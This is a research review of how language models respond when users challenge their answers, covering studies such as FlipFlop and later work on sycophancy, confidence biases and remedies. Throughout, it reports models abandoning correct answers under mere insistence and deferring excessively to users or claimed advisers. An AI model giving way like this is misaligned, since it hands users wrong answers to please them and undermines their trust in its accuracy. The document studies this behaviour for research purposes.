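*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reported an early, large test of how models respond to pressure. In its FlipFlop experiment, ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, did seven classification tasks. After each answer, a simulated user sent one of five challenges, such as "Are you sure?" The user never gave a reason or named another answer, but in two of the challenges mentioned a teacher's opinion or a PhD. For each model, the researchers left out tasks on which it had barely beaten guessing, because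 it had little accuracy to lose.

Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy on average. The loss depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up. Accuracy fell 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6 points, because about 88% of its first answers were right and changing a wrong answer can produce another wrong one.

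### Room to reconsider

The damage done by a challenge that gives no reasons may depend on how much the model writes before it answers again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer from four small open models, and limited the length of their replies.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Damage rate | Repair rate | Change in accuracy |
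|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

When the models had more room to write, the repair rate rose far more than the damage rate, as one would expect if they reworked the problem instead of giving in. However, they had given their first answers without reasoning, so part of the gain may come from reasoning for the first time and not from the challenge. The FlipFlop models could write up to 200 tokens, but their median reply to a challenge was 36 words, so they probably reworked few problems.

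The effect of pushback also depends on model size. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models lost about 42% of their right answers under pushback and repaired only 12% to 14% of their wrong ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026), the ratio of damage to repair fell as models grew, and the two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 50%.

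### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Models often hold on to their answers too firmly, yet give them up too readily when challenged. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) trace this to two biases in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Most of their results are for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, after fitting a temperature that gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09.

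In a second prompt, the researchers told Gemma what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma could not remember a hidden answer as a person would, because a language model has only the text in its prompt. This gave 36 combinations, each tested on 2,000 questions.

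Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. If the model has confidence $c$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $q$ disagrees, its confidence should become

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-q)}{c\,(1-q) + (1-c)\,q}$$

With 80% confidence and a 70% accurate adviser, the new confidence is 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%, so the model should keep its answer.

Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when the adviser gave no answer and its own first answer was hidden. When the first answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was 0.21 too high, although the prompt contained no new evidence about the question. Across all conditions, Gemma changed its first answer 13% of the time when that answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden.

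Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. A change 2.6 times the ideal size would lower the 80% confidence in the example to about 37%, and the model would switch answers.

According to the formula, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues again hid Gemma's first answer and measured the confidence below which it switched more than half the time.

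| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss, so a model should ignore its advice. Gemma usually followed the advice unless it was more than 77% confident in its own answer.

The two biases move confidence in opposite directions. With the first answer visible, opposing advice still had about twice its proper weight, after the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing the answer. In the example, the advice would lower confidence by about 34 percentage points and the visible answer would raise it by 21. Confidence would end near 67%, so the model would keep its answer. Adding average effects is only a rough guide, but the result matches what Gemma did. Gemma switched after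 opposing advice 85% of the time when its answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. The same model can therefore appear to resist advice or give way to it easily, depending on which bias is stronger in a given conversation.

The tendency to keep the first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues of higher confidence in answers presented as a model's own. Simple copying does not explain the tendency either, because when the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one in an easy task, Gemma changed it 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its own right answers. GPT-4o also had both biases. However, all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the advice came from a supposed second model, not from an insistent user.

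A model's confidence after it revises an answer does not show whether it corrected itself or gave way to pressure. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer under pressure gave the new wrong answer a probability above 0.9 in 77% of cases. Before the pressure, that answer's probability had been about 0.06. Asking the model how confident it is may not help, since *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

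### Frontier models in 2026

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for sycophancy, which is excessive deference to a user. It compared each conversation with a copy that left out only the user's objection, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure.

Six of the models also did arithmetic problems with known answers, and two responded to pressure in opposite ways. When the user expressed a fairly confident contrary opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. It wrote out calculations in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most kinds of polite pressure, so it seems to have reworked the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, mostly without writing out any calculation.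 Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's compliance.

Many benchmarks apply pressure only to right answers. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student disputes correct solutions to engineering problems. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5% of the solutions, compared with 92.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 76% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models differed widely in their resistance to pressure, but a model that approved every solution, right or wrong, would score 100%.

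Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) gave four frontier models suggested answers that differed from the models' own. Half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer, and half would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore resisted users partly because it resisted suggestions in general. These averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well either model told them apart.

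The models do not seem to give way mainly to please the user. In another of their experiments, a user's false claim influenced the models about as much when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the answer.

### Lowering compliance without raising stubbornness

A model that never changes an answer loses no accuracy under pressure, so a smaller loss does not show that a remedy works. Laban and colleagues cut Mistral 7B's loss of accuracy by 60% by training it on synthetic conversations, but that figure alone does not show whether the model learned to judge challenges or only to resist them.

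Several remedies for giving way to pressure have also made models less open to correction. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models deferred less but also accepted fewer suggestions from reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models. Lee changed the internal activations of Qwen3 4B, which lowered its damage rate from 6.1% to zero but also lowered its repair rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. That test allowed no reasoning before the final answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same trade-off.

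He, Xu and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* with a method that requires no training. The model marks which parts of a prompt are user pressure and which are relevant information, and the method then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. When a user insisted on one answer and a passage supported another, the method lowered the share of cases in which Qwen3.5 9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%, and raised the share in which it followed the passage from 44% to 58%.

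But He and colleagues used only questions the model had first answered correctly, with passages that contradicted those answers. So the gain is in following a supplied text over a user, not in correcting real mistakes.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models' tendency to give up an answer when a user pushes back in conversation comes from post-training. It also finds that holding answers firmly and deferring to users are separate properties. No model in the study had every desirable property, but each property appeared in some model, so a single training recipe might combine them. Shapira and colleagues still describe separating compliance from useful revision as an open goal.

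### When no answer is correct

Suppose a model rates an essay 7 out of 10, then lowers the rating to 5 after the user calls the essay weak. The user may have spotted a fault, may have stricter standards or may only be insistent, and a 5 is defensible in all three cases. If the rating is supposed to match this user's taste, the change is an improvement whatever caused it. A researcher can't compare corrected errors with new ones here, because neither rating is wrong.

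Borrowing labels from a benchmark does not solve the problem. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, most of them from 2024, that experts or a majority favoured the other of two answers. On factual questions, the average repair rate was 40% and the average damage rate was 32%. On moral questions, which took their labels from the ETHICS benchmark, both rates were 37%. They conclude that the models could not tell good moral pressure from bad.

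However, the models' first answers matched the moral labels only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the "right" and "wrong" answers are effectively two random groups, and pressure should change both equally often. The result may therefore reflect the labels or the question format as much as how the models handle pressure.

A researcher can test a model's consistency without a correct answer by starting the same conversation from each of two opposing answers and having the user object to both. A model with a stable view should move toward that view more readily than away from it. Huang and Zhang did something similar with 240 short moral stories. They asked each model for its verdict 21 times, then began some conversations with the verdict it gave less often. In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which the model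 abandoned this verdict by 33 to 77 percentage points, compared with conversations where nobody objected. Other wordings had much the same effect. Much of this apparent compliance was a return to the model's usual view.

Huang and Zhang also found that a contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's own verdicts on a story were split than when all 21 agreed. Giving way is easier to justify on the split stories, because the model had no firm view of them.

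Researchers can also test whether a model responds to reasons or to insistence. A user argues for the same rating in three ways: by giving a relevant reason, by giving an irrelevant reason of the same length, and by repeating the demand. A model that weighs reasons should change its rating most after the relevant one. The irrelevant reason controls for length, which can have an effect on its own. When Huang and Zhang added a rationale to a model's own earlier verdict, the model became slightly more resistant to changing it, but filler text that claimed careful thought without giving an argument had much of the same effect.

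A test that tells correction apart from giving way needs more than one form of pressure. A contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, and a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, how they ranked when given contrary opinions was almost unrelated to how they ranked when challenged.

### Comparison with how people change their minds

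Another possible standard is whether the arguments that persuade a model also persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their minds. Its data consisted of 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the original poster and one that had not. Eight models played the role of the poster and judged each reply separately.

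Agreement with the posters was slight for all eight models, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Since half of the replies had succeeded, the models were right on 54% to 59% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed greatly in how readily they changed position, but both were poor at separating the replies that had persuaded people from those that had not. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% of the persuasive replies and 27% of the others, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% and 75%. Low agreement therefore did not mean that all the models gave way too easily. All eight models became more resistant when they instead predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers.

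People and models both found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. People were also more persuaded by replies that added new content, and models by replies that stayed close to the post's wording. Purely emotional replies, which made up only about 1% of the total, persuaded 42% of people and 24% of models.

Perfect agreement is unrealistic because a poster's reaction depends on beliefs and experiences that the post may not mention. Some replies marked as failures may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. Since the models were playing someone else, the study measures how well they imitate people's changes of mind, not how easily they abandon their own judgements.
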